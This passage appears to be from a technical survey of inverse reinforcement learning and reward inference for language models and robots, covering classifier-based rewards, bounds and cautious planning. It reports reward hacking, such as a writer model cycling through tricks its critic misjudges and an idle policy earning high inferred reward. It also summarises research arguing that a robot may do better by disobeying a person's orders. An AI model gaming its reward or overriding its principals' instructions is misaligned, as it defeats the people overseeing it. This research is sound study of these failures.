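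Developers learn rewards more often from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers, than from demonstrations. They fit the reward with the same formula that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, says comparisons are popular because developers can easily collect them on a large scale, but notes that they can be noisy and expensive. For tasks with a definite right answer, a program called a verifier can check the result and supply the reward. Unlike comparisons, which also include a worse answer, demonstrations include only answers that someone thought worth giving, so the learner has to get its bad examples elsewhere.

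### Using the model's own answers as a contrast

In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use the model's own answers for this purpose.

1. Start with a language model and a set of prompts with demonstrated answers.
2. Have the model write its own answer to each prompt.
3. Adjust the reward so that it is higher for the demonstrated answers and lower for the model's.
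4. Train the model to earn more of this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
5. Return to step 2.

If step 4 finds the best policy, the probability of an answer is

P(answer) = P₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / λ) / Z,

where P₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, λ is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method looks for the reward under which the demonstrated answers are most probable. This is a version of noisy rationality in which 1/λ plays the part of β, so common mistakes look valuable here too.

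Supervised fine-tuning and reward learning both maximise the probability of the demonstrated answers, so they are more alike than they seem. In an example from Li and colleagues, the starting model gives equal probability to three possible answers to a prompt, and only the third is demonstrated. Fine-tuning moves all the probability to that answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2 and λ is 1, reward learning gives it 79% and each of the others about 11%. With no limit on rewards, its probability would approach 100% under reward learning too.

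*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning already learns an implicit reward for every token. This reward can be useful for further training. But as in the economists' models, some reward fits any set of choices perfectly, so the existence of such a reward doesn't show that the model has separated the writers' aims from their mistakes.

Li and colleagues first tested their method on a small model with 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the 10,000 demonstrations that a separate reward model scored highest, and ran the steps only once. The trained model's answers scored higher than those of a model fine-tuned on the same data, but the scores came from the same reward model that had selected the data. Another version of the method needs less computation and has no separate reward. It raises the probability of demonstrated answers and lowers that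 of answers written by earlier versions of the model. This version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six public tests from 59.5% to 61.0%.

Li and colleagues describe their data as human demonstrations, but language models wrote the answers in both datasets, so these results are not evidence about human demonstrators. In the first dataset, people only chose the better of two model-written answers.

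Wulfmeier and colleagues used human-written material, including solutions to school mathematics problems. They found that inverse soft-Q learning, the standard method in the tests of IRLEED, gave small gains in performance and larger gains in variety over ordinary fine-tuning. The correlation between the inferred reward and the usual scores for each task, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. The rewards implied by ordinary fine-tuning had almost no correlation with any score. The scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with a reference text, so the inferred reward agreed much more closely with resemblance to a reference than with whether an answer was correct.

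### Quality or authorship?

In step 3, the learner in effect trains a classifier to tell people's answers from the model's. Anything that distinguishes the two can earn reward, whether or not it makes an answer better.

Suppose 20% of people's answers contain a spelling mistake, but only 1% of the model's do. Suppose also that people are right 90% of the time and the model 80%. If the reward is the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote the answer, and spelling and correctness are independent, then misspelling a word raises the model's reward by about 3.2, while getting the answer right raises it by only about 0.8.

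As the model makes more spelling mistakes, they become weaker evidence that a person wrote the answer, and they stop earning reward once the model makes them as often as people do. If training succeeds completely, the classifier can't tell the model's answers from people's, so it gives every answer the same reward and is useless elsewhere. Adversarial IRL in control tasks avoids this problem by including the policy's own probability in the classifier's formula, a term that a plain classifier lacks.

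*Inverse-RLignment* (2024) warns that a classifier may separate responses by verb choice or format instead of quality. It proposes training the reward to distinguish the starting model's answers from those of the same model after fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Both sets then come from closely related models, so accidental differences in style should matter less. But the fine-tuned model has also copied some of the demonstrators' mistakes, which the reward can still favour.

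Designers can also limit the classifier's inputs. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, build the reward from a small set of features of the whole response. They report that it improves results both when used to choose among finished answers and when used to train a model. This kind of reward can favour only what its features reflect. Leaving out spelling keeps it from favouring spelling mistakes, but designers have to know in advance roughly what matters so that they can include features that reflect qualities such as honesty.

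*Right in the Right Way* (2026) counts the classifier's score only if a verifier first finds the model's answer correct. This prevents human-sounding wrong answers from receiving a high reward. The model answers in the classifier's training data have all passed the same check, so it learns how people's answers differ from the model's correct ones. The method works only for tasks that a program can check.

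### Learning from finished answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but most human demonstrations contain only the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tries to use such demonstrations to teach a model to reason. One language model acts as both writer and critic. The writer reasons about a question and gives an answer. The critic reasons about this answer and the demonstrated one, then either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and the writer earns 1 for fooling it. For a tie, the writer earns 0.6 and the critic slightly less.

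The researchers tested the method on three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24, general mathematics, and writing poems. The table shows the share of correct answers for the two mathematical tasks and, for poems, how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the model's poem to the original.

| Task and model size | Source of demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned critic | Verifier |
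|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24, 1.5 billion parameters | GPT-5 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | Reference answers without reasoning | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7 billion | Human poets | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

The critic was clearly more useful than fine-tuning in all three tasks. In mathematics, though, the critic was given the correct answer during training, so its task was largely to check whether two answers matched. That is useful but has little to do with inferring a person's aims.

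Only the poems are evidence about human demonstrators, and they are indirect evidence. The poets weren't responding to the prompts, which GPT-5 wrote afterwards to fit the poems. GPT-5 also judged the results, so the test doesn't show whether human readers would agree. It still preferred the original poem to the model's three times out of four.

Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to choose the best of 16 answers through a knockout tournament. This raised the largest model's accuracy in mathematics from 57.8% to 68.4%, but its win rate against the poets stayed at 25.0%. Training with the critic had improved the model's poems, but the critic could not reliably pick out the best ones, at least as judged by GPT-5.

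### Rewards from worked solutions

Other demonstrations include the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) try to infer a reward for the reasoning. People wrote the school mathematics solutions in their data, while language models wrote the medical and general science solutions. Doctors checked the quality of the medical ones.

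Fanconi and colleagues took steps to stop the classifier from learning to recognize who wrote a solution. The good examples include the demonstrated solutions and any solution by the model that reaches the same final answer. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the demonstrations with deliberate errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Both the good and bad examples therefore contain text by the model and text in the demonstrator's style.

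They tested how much this matters with a smaller model on school mathematics. When the classifier only separated demonstrations from the model's solutions, the reward had a correlation of 0.18 with correctness and 0.28 with format. Including matching answers and damaged copies raised the correlation with correctness to 0.54 and lowered the correlation with format to 0.11. Sorting solutions by their final answers also raised the trained model's accuracy from 31% to 56%, and adding damaged copies made little further difference.

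The next table gives accuracy on school mathematics after training. All the training used the human-written solutions. The reward could score a solution once at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward at the end | Reward every 15 tokens | Reward at every token | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
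| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.6% |

With the reward at the end, all three models gained about 14 to 16 points over fine-tuning. But the learning method used information about which of the model's solutions reached the demonstrator's answer, and in school mathematics this is almost the same information a verifier provides. The gains may therefore come more from these answers than from what the classifier learned from people's reasoning. In the medical and science tasks, the best learned reward beat fine-tuning by at most about 2.5 points, and it did worse than fine-tuning for one of the three models.

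Fanconi and colleagues also report that a sharp fall in the reward can show where a solution goes wrong. In the best case, the fall came within seven tokens of the error 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The errors in this test were changed numbers and operators, the same kinds of errors the classifier was trained on. Mistakes that people make, such as misreading the question, may be harder to locate.

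### Transfer to new prompts, tasks and models

All these studies tested their models on prompts held out from training, which is reasonable evidence that the rewards work on new prompts of a familiar kind. Fanconi and colleagues also tested rewards in unfamiliar settings. They built rewards on two language models, trained each reward on one of the three subjects, and used the rewards to choose among 16 solutions by a third model. The choices were better than random ones in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. A reward learned from medical reasoning improved the choice of school mathematics solutions by at least 12 points.

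Medical reasoning contains little school arithmetic, so this reward must measure something more general. That may be sound reasoning, or signs that usually accompany it, such as a solution that doesn't contradict itself. Either would help to choose among ordinary solutions, but a model trained on a reward for the signs could learn to produce them without the reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues did not train a new model on a transferred reward, so their results don't show which of the two the reward measures.

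A new prompt can also raise a consideration, like the dog asleep in the hallway, that is missing from the demonstrations. School mathematics problems nearly always have an answer, so demonstrators hardly ever write that a question can't be answered. A reward learned from their solutions gives a model no reason to say so, and might penalise such a reply for being unlike the demonstrations.

### Flawed answers and strong optimisation

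Suppose 100 people try to name the world's largest desert. Eighty write "the Sahara" and twenty write "Antarctica", which is correct. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and λ is 1, the best-fitting reward is higher for "the Sahara" by log 4, or about 1.39. A model trained on this reward makes the mistake 80% of the time, as people do. If a developer then lowers λ to 0.25 to optimise the reward more strongly, the model makes the mistake 99.6% of the time. Stronger optimisation makes the model favour the majority's answer more, so if eighty people had been right, the same change would have removed nearly all the mistakes.

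Fanconi and colleagues' use of matching answers doesn't help when the demonstrator is wrong. If the demonstrator wrote that the world's largest desert is the Sahara, a solution by the model that reaches the correct answer, Antarctica, counts as a bad example.

There is little direct evidence on how human mistakes affect rewards learned from text. Li and colleagues say their method is robust to low-quality data, but their main tests used answers selected for high scores and a dataset known for its quality. The tool-use test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* used flawed answers, but they came from simulated demonstrators.

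Strong optimisation can also exploit errors in the reward that do not come from the demonstrators. When Fanconi and colleagues scored every token, the learned reward sometimes kept rising during training while accuracy did not. They suspect that the classifier's mistakes about single tokens add up to a noisy signal. This can be very harmful, as the model that scored 38.4% in the table above reached 70.1% by copying the same human solutions.

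Cai and colleagues found that the writer exploited its critic by using a pattern that the critic misjudged. The writer switched to another pattern when the critic learned to detect the first, then returned to the first once the critic could no longer detect it. Eventually the critic labeled every comparison a tie, and learning stopped. To prevent this, the researchers kept all past answers and drew half of the critic's training examples from them. Training was then stable in mathematics, but the rewards still oscillated when the model wrote poems, and the researchers note that the critic may favor very different answers at different stages of training.

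That makes it hard to say which reward the method has inferred from the poets. The critic is also useful partly because it keeps learning about the writer's latest tricks. Another model trained on a frozen critic may find tricks that the critic has never seen. The models in both studies had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. A more capable writer would probably find such tricks faster, but a more capable critic might recognise more of them.

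## How can errors in an inferred reward be detected and contained?

A language model trained on a learned reward can produce answers that the reward overvalues. Engineers can look for such errors before relying on a reward and limit the harm from any they miss. Measures such as EPIC and STARC don't help with this because they compare an inferred reward with the true one, which nobody has.

### Tests before use

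One way to detect errors is to freeze the inferred reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. An agent that learned alongside the reward may behave well only because it no longer visits the places where the reward is wrong. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on rewards inferred from simulated comparisons between an agent's attempts. In one task, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents rarely left it, so there was little data about the outer room, and the neural network trained to infer the reward sometimes assigned high values to parts of that room by accident. Some of the new agents went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging the rewards from five networks removed these failures, because an accidental high value in one network shrinks when averaged with four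 others.

In a simulated running task, the original agent ran better when it trained longer between comparisons, but new agents trained on the resulting reward ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect this happened because nearly all the comparisons were between good attempts, which left the reward unreliable for an untrained agent.

Retraining an agent on the inferred reward reveals more when the environment is altered. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward for moving onto a goal block in a small grid. The reward worked in its original environment even though it responded to the wrong feature of the image. In a grid with an object that destroys the goal, it would lead an agent to that object, which earns nothing under the true reward.

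But retraining can't reveal a mistake that the demonstrators share. An agent trained on the swapped reward, in which the viewpoint is worth 10 and the summit 2, heads for the viewpoint, which is the correct behavior under that reward. Somebody has to notice that the hiker didn't want this.

Another test is how well the reward predicts demonstrations the learner has not seen. This can expose overconfidence that game scores don't show. In Pong, Bajgar and colleagues found that their Bayesian method and inverse soft-Q learning scored almost the same (19.7 and 20.0). But the average log-probability of held-out expert actions was −2.09 for the Bayesian method and −12.43 for inverse soft-Q learning, which uses a single estimate and is penalised heavily when it is confident and wrong.

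The held-out demonstrations should come from people who are unlikely to share the first group's errors. More short-sighted hikers would confirm the swapped reward. A guide who goes to the summit would be strong evidence against it, since the swapped reward gives that choice a probability of only 0.05% if β is 1.

Engineers can also search for behaviour that earns a high inferred reward but that people reject. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, did this with Bayesian REX, a version of T-REX that infers many possible rewards from a ranking. In the game Beam Rider, they noticed that better players played longer games, and suspected the inferred reward might favour longer games. They tried a policy that does nothing, which keeps the game going until the software times out. Its predicted reward was 102.5, compared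 with 57.6 for the best of four trained programs, yet it scored no points. Such a search finds only behaviour that someone thinks to test or an optimiser happens to discover, and people can reject only what they recognise as bad.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to repair a flawed reward. The method optimises the flawed reward, collects preferences between the resulting behaviour and a reference policy's behaviour, and uses them to learn a correction. The correction stays small where the flawed reward already ranks a pair correctly. Otherwise, it tends to lower the reward of the rejected behaviour rather than raise that of the preferred one.

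This procedure took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although the flawed rewards were hand-written and the comparisons were simulated. It works best when the flawed reward overvalues something. If the reference policy came from the short-sighted hikers, both sides of every comparison would end at the viewpoint, and no comparison would include the summit unless the program also tried other policies, as one version does.

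### Keeping several candidate rewards

Tests will miss some errors, so a learner can keep every reward that fits the evidence reasonably well. Suppose a machine that has learned from a gardener finds an unfamiliar plant, and two rewards are equally likely. Under reward A, the gardener wants the plant gone, and under reward B, the gardener treasures it.

| Action | Reward under A | Reward under B | Average |
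|---|---|---|---|
| Dig it out | 30 | −20 | 5 |
| Trim it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that maximises the average reward digs out the plant, which is disastrous if B is correct. A cautious machine trims it, which is acceptable either way. Asking the gardener is better still if the answer is reliable, because the machine can then dig if A is correct and trim if B is. This gives an average reward of 17, which is 12 more than digging without asking, so asking is worthwhile unless it lowers the reward by more than 12.

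The cautious choice depends on where each reward has its zero. Adding 60 to every outcome's reward under B would not change what the gardener prefers. But digging would then earn at least 30 under either reward, while trimming might earn only 4, so a machine that guards against the worst case would dig. Designers can't infer such constants from the gardener's behaviour, so they have to choose a reference point, such as a reward of 0 for leaving the plant alone under every candidate.

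### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this approach to rewards that a person has written. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the settings the designer had in mind. If w′ is the written reward and w the true one, they assume that

P(w′ | w) is proportional to exp(β × J),

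where J is the expected true reward of the behaviour that w′ produces in the design setting. This is noisy rationality again, with writing a reward as the action.

In their test, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The design map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contain 5% lava. Because the design map has no lava, the weight given to lava doesn't affect how the robot behaves on it. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the learner's sample of candidate rewards includes some that penalise it heavily.

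The robot scores each step of a route using the candidate reward function that rates that step lowest, then takes the route with the highest total. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. Of the several reference points tested, the best one assigned zero reward to the average features of behaviour in the design setting.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. It still avoided most of the lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for a target.

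The same reasoning applies to a reward inferred from demonstrations. One approximation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computes how a robot with the written reward would behave in the design setting, then runs ordinary IRL on that behaviour as if it had been demonstrated.

The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method assumes that a designer's errors are random, so it does not cover systematic bias. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, explains that the learner must also know which rewards the designer could have written and how the robot would behave under each.

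### Bounds on the loss

A set of candidate rewards can also provide a bound on how badly a given policy might do. Brown and Niekum (2017) compute such a bound in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

1. Sample many rewards from the Bayesian IRL posterior.
2. Under each one, compute how much the policy loses compared with the best policy.
3. Sort the losses and report the value that 95% of them fall below, with a small margin because the sample is limited.

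They tested this on 200 random grids, using policies from Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. With one demonstration, the average bound was 0.94, and the true loss was below the bound 98% of the time. An older bound, which doesn't use a posterior, was 142.59. That is useless here because no policy could lose more than 10, given that the absolute values of the reward weights summed to 1 and γ was 0.9. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

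In a driving simulation, the method ranked three policies correctly after one demonstration of safe driving. The bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoided collisions, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A cruder bound, based on how far a policy's average features could differ from the demonstrator's, ranked the safe policy last because it preferred the right-hand lane, while the demonstrator had used all the lanes.

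Bayesian REX makes similar calculations possible for video games. It can draw 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes on a laptop, because checking a candidate against a ranking doesn't require finding the best policy. The table shows the average predicted reward of several policies and a lower bound that 95% of the candidates' predictions exceed. Bayesian REX learned the trained policy in Breakout from 12 ranked demonstrations.

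| Game and policy | Average prediction | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best of four trained programs | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained policy | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained policy, after two more rankings | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing, after two more rankings | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

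In Beam Rider, the bound revealed the trick that the average had hidden, but in Breakout it made the good policy look more dangerous than doing nothing. The best Breakout demonstration had scored only 32, so the good policy did things no demonstrator had done, and some candidate rewards penalised them. A low bound is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence. The researchers ranked one game played by each policy against the original demonstrations, which corrected both judgements.

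### Planning for the bad cases

A machine can also take these bad cases into account when it chooses its policy. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a method called BROIL, which maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst cases),

where the worst cases are, say, the 5% of candidate rewards under which the policy does worst. With λ at 1, the machine ignores risk, and with λ at 0, it considers only the worst cases. In the garden example, digging is worth 5λ − 20(1 − λ), and trimming is always worth 4, so the machine digs only if λ is above 0.96. The researchers warn against ignoring the average altogether, since a car that did so might never merge onto a busy motorway.

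As in the garden example, a cautious policy's behaviour depends on what its returns are measured against. In one test, a demonstrator had kept to white cells and avoided red ones, but the penalty for each colour was uncertain. A policy chosen for its worst-case return cut through a red cell, because a long walk over white cells might also carry a large penalty. When returns were measured relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red entirely.

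*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to continuous movements. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. The learner received five comparisons between demonstrations. None of the demonstrations entered one region of the table, so that region's inferred weight could be anything from −1 to 1. In the test environments, the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. Over 200 steps, the cautious policy spent an average of 1.7 steps in the region, compared with 13.5 for a policy based on the average reward and 28.4 for one based on the single best-fitting reward. It also spent the most time at the target, averaging 102.0 steps, compared with 94.5 and 16.8 for the other two policies, respectively.

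In another test, a simulated robot learned to collect litter from three comparisons. It picked up 8.4 pieces with the cautious method and 1.6 with the average reward, which valued staying in the right area about as much as picking up litter. But the researchers reported the result for the best value of λ they tried, and identifying that value requires the true score.

On 100 random grids, Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 method inferred a posterior whose 90% ranges for each reward contained the true value 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier method built for large problems. But the method was less accurate about rare bad cases. Planning cautiously with its posterior raised the return in the worst tenth of cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, and lowered the average return from 106.4 to 89.6. With a slower and more exact sampler, cautious planning raised the worst-case return from 59.9 to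 62.1, and lowered the average only from 112.1 to 107.7.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has the machine learn less during training from rewards that are likely to be wrong. This too works only if the machine is uncertain about the rewards that are actually wrong.

### Asking people for more

Comparisons can help when demonstrations are poor because a task is hard to perform. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) uses a person's demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward, then asks the person to compare pairs of robot movements. In simulations, this was much more efficient than comparisons alone. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) takes the same approach and also accounts for how well people can answer each question.

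Comparisons can also correct errors caused by short-sighted planning. Suppose the hiker sees both complete walks from the far fork and prefers the one to the summit. If β is 1, this answer favours the true reward over the swapped one by about 2,200 to 1. One left turn favours the swapped reward by 118 to 1, so the answer outweighs it. Two left turns favour the swapped reward by nearly 14,000 to 1, which is more than one answer can outweigh. If the learner keeps misreading the hiker's behaviour, it will need more and more comparisons to compensate.

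Corrections, such as pushing a robot's arm as it moves, show what a person dislikes about a particular movement. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop but the robot's reward has no feature for laptops, the robot may infer that the person wants the arm to stay closer to the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) addresses this by having the robot check how well any of its candidate rewards explains the push. If none explains it well, the robot learns little from it. Experiments with a real robot arm and a user study showed that this helps the robot detect input it can't explain. But a wrong reward sometimes explains the input fairly well, and the robot then treats the remaining mismatch as slight noise. Freedman and colleagues add that the learner also needs information about which corrections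 the person could have made.

Direct questions are most useful for things that never came up in the demonstrations, such as the dog in the hallway. As with rankings, none of this feedback fixes a false belief, such as the office worker's belief that her colleague prefers tea. Someone has to tell her what he likes, or the machine has to ask him.

### When to follow an order

An order is also evidence of what a person wants, and a machine may have reason to think a particular order is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives one order per round and can carry it out or do something else. The person knows the true reward, a weighted sum of features, but gives noisily rational orders. The robot learns the weights from these orders.

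Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot's model is correct, choosing the action with the highest average reward under its posterior does at least as well, on average, as obeying the person, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, the robot follows an order only when the order is the best choice. When the person is more erratic, the robot eventually gains more by disobeying but takes longer to learn what the person wants.

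A missing feature can reverse this result. Suppose the office worker usually orders tea but wants water on hot days, and the robot has no feature for temperature. After many orders for tea, it treats a request for water as a mistake and brings tea. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

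They also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, finds the weights that best explain that order alone. If the robot has the right features, the ordered action should nearly always be the best one under those weights. If it often isn't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them otherwise.

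The check does not detect systematic mistakes. If the hiker always orders the robot to go to the viewpoint, a high weight on viewpoints explains every order perfectly, so the robot detects no error and obeys.

### Confident and wrong

Bounds and cautious planning fail in the same way when the behavioural model is wrong. Brown and Niekum tested their bound on demonstrators who acted at random 20% of the time. The bound was reliable when the learner assumed a β between about 1 and 10. It often understated the loss when β was 50, because the learner treated random actions as deliberate. Bajgar and colleagues obtained their accurate ranges with simulated demonstrators who behaved as the learner assumed.

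Even the right β doesn't help when the bias is systematic. After two left turns at the far fork, a learner that started with even odds gives the true reward a probability of about 0.007%. A 95% bound on the loss from going to the viewpoint is therefore zero, although the true loss is 4.76 each time. Cautious planning makes no difference either, because the true reward is too improbable to affect the average over the worst 5% of cases.

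A learner can reduce this overconfidence by also treating the behavioural model as uncertain. Suppose it starts with equal odds that the hiker plans the whole route or looks only two steps ahead. It still gives the true reward a probability of about 27% after two left turns and about 10% after ten. That is high enough for a cautious planner to take the true reward into account and for asking about the summit to seem worthwhile. But this protects only against biases included in the candidate behavioural models.
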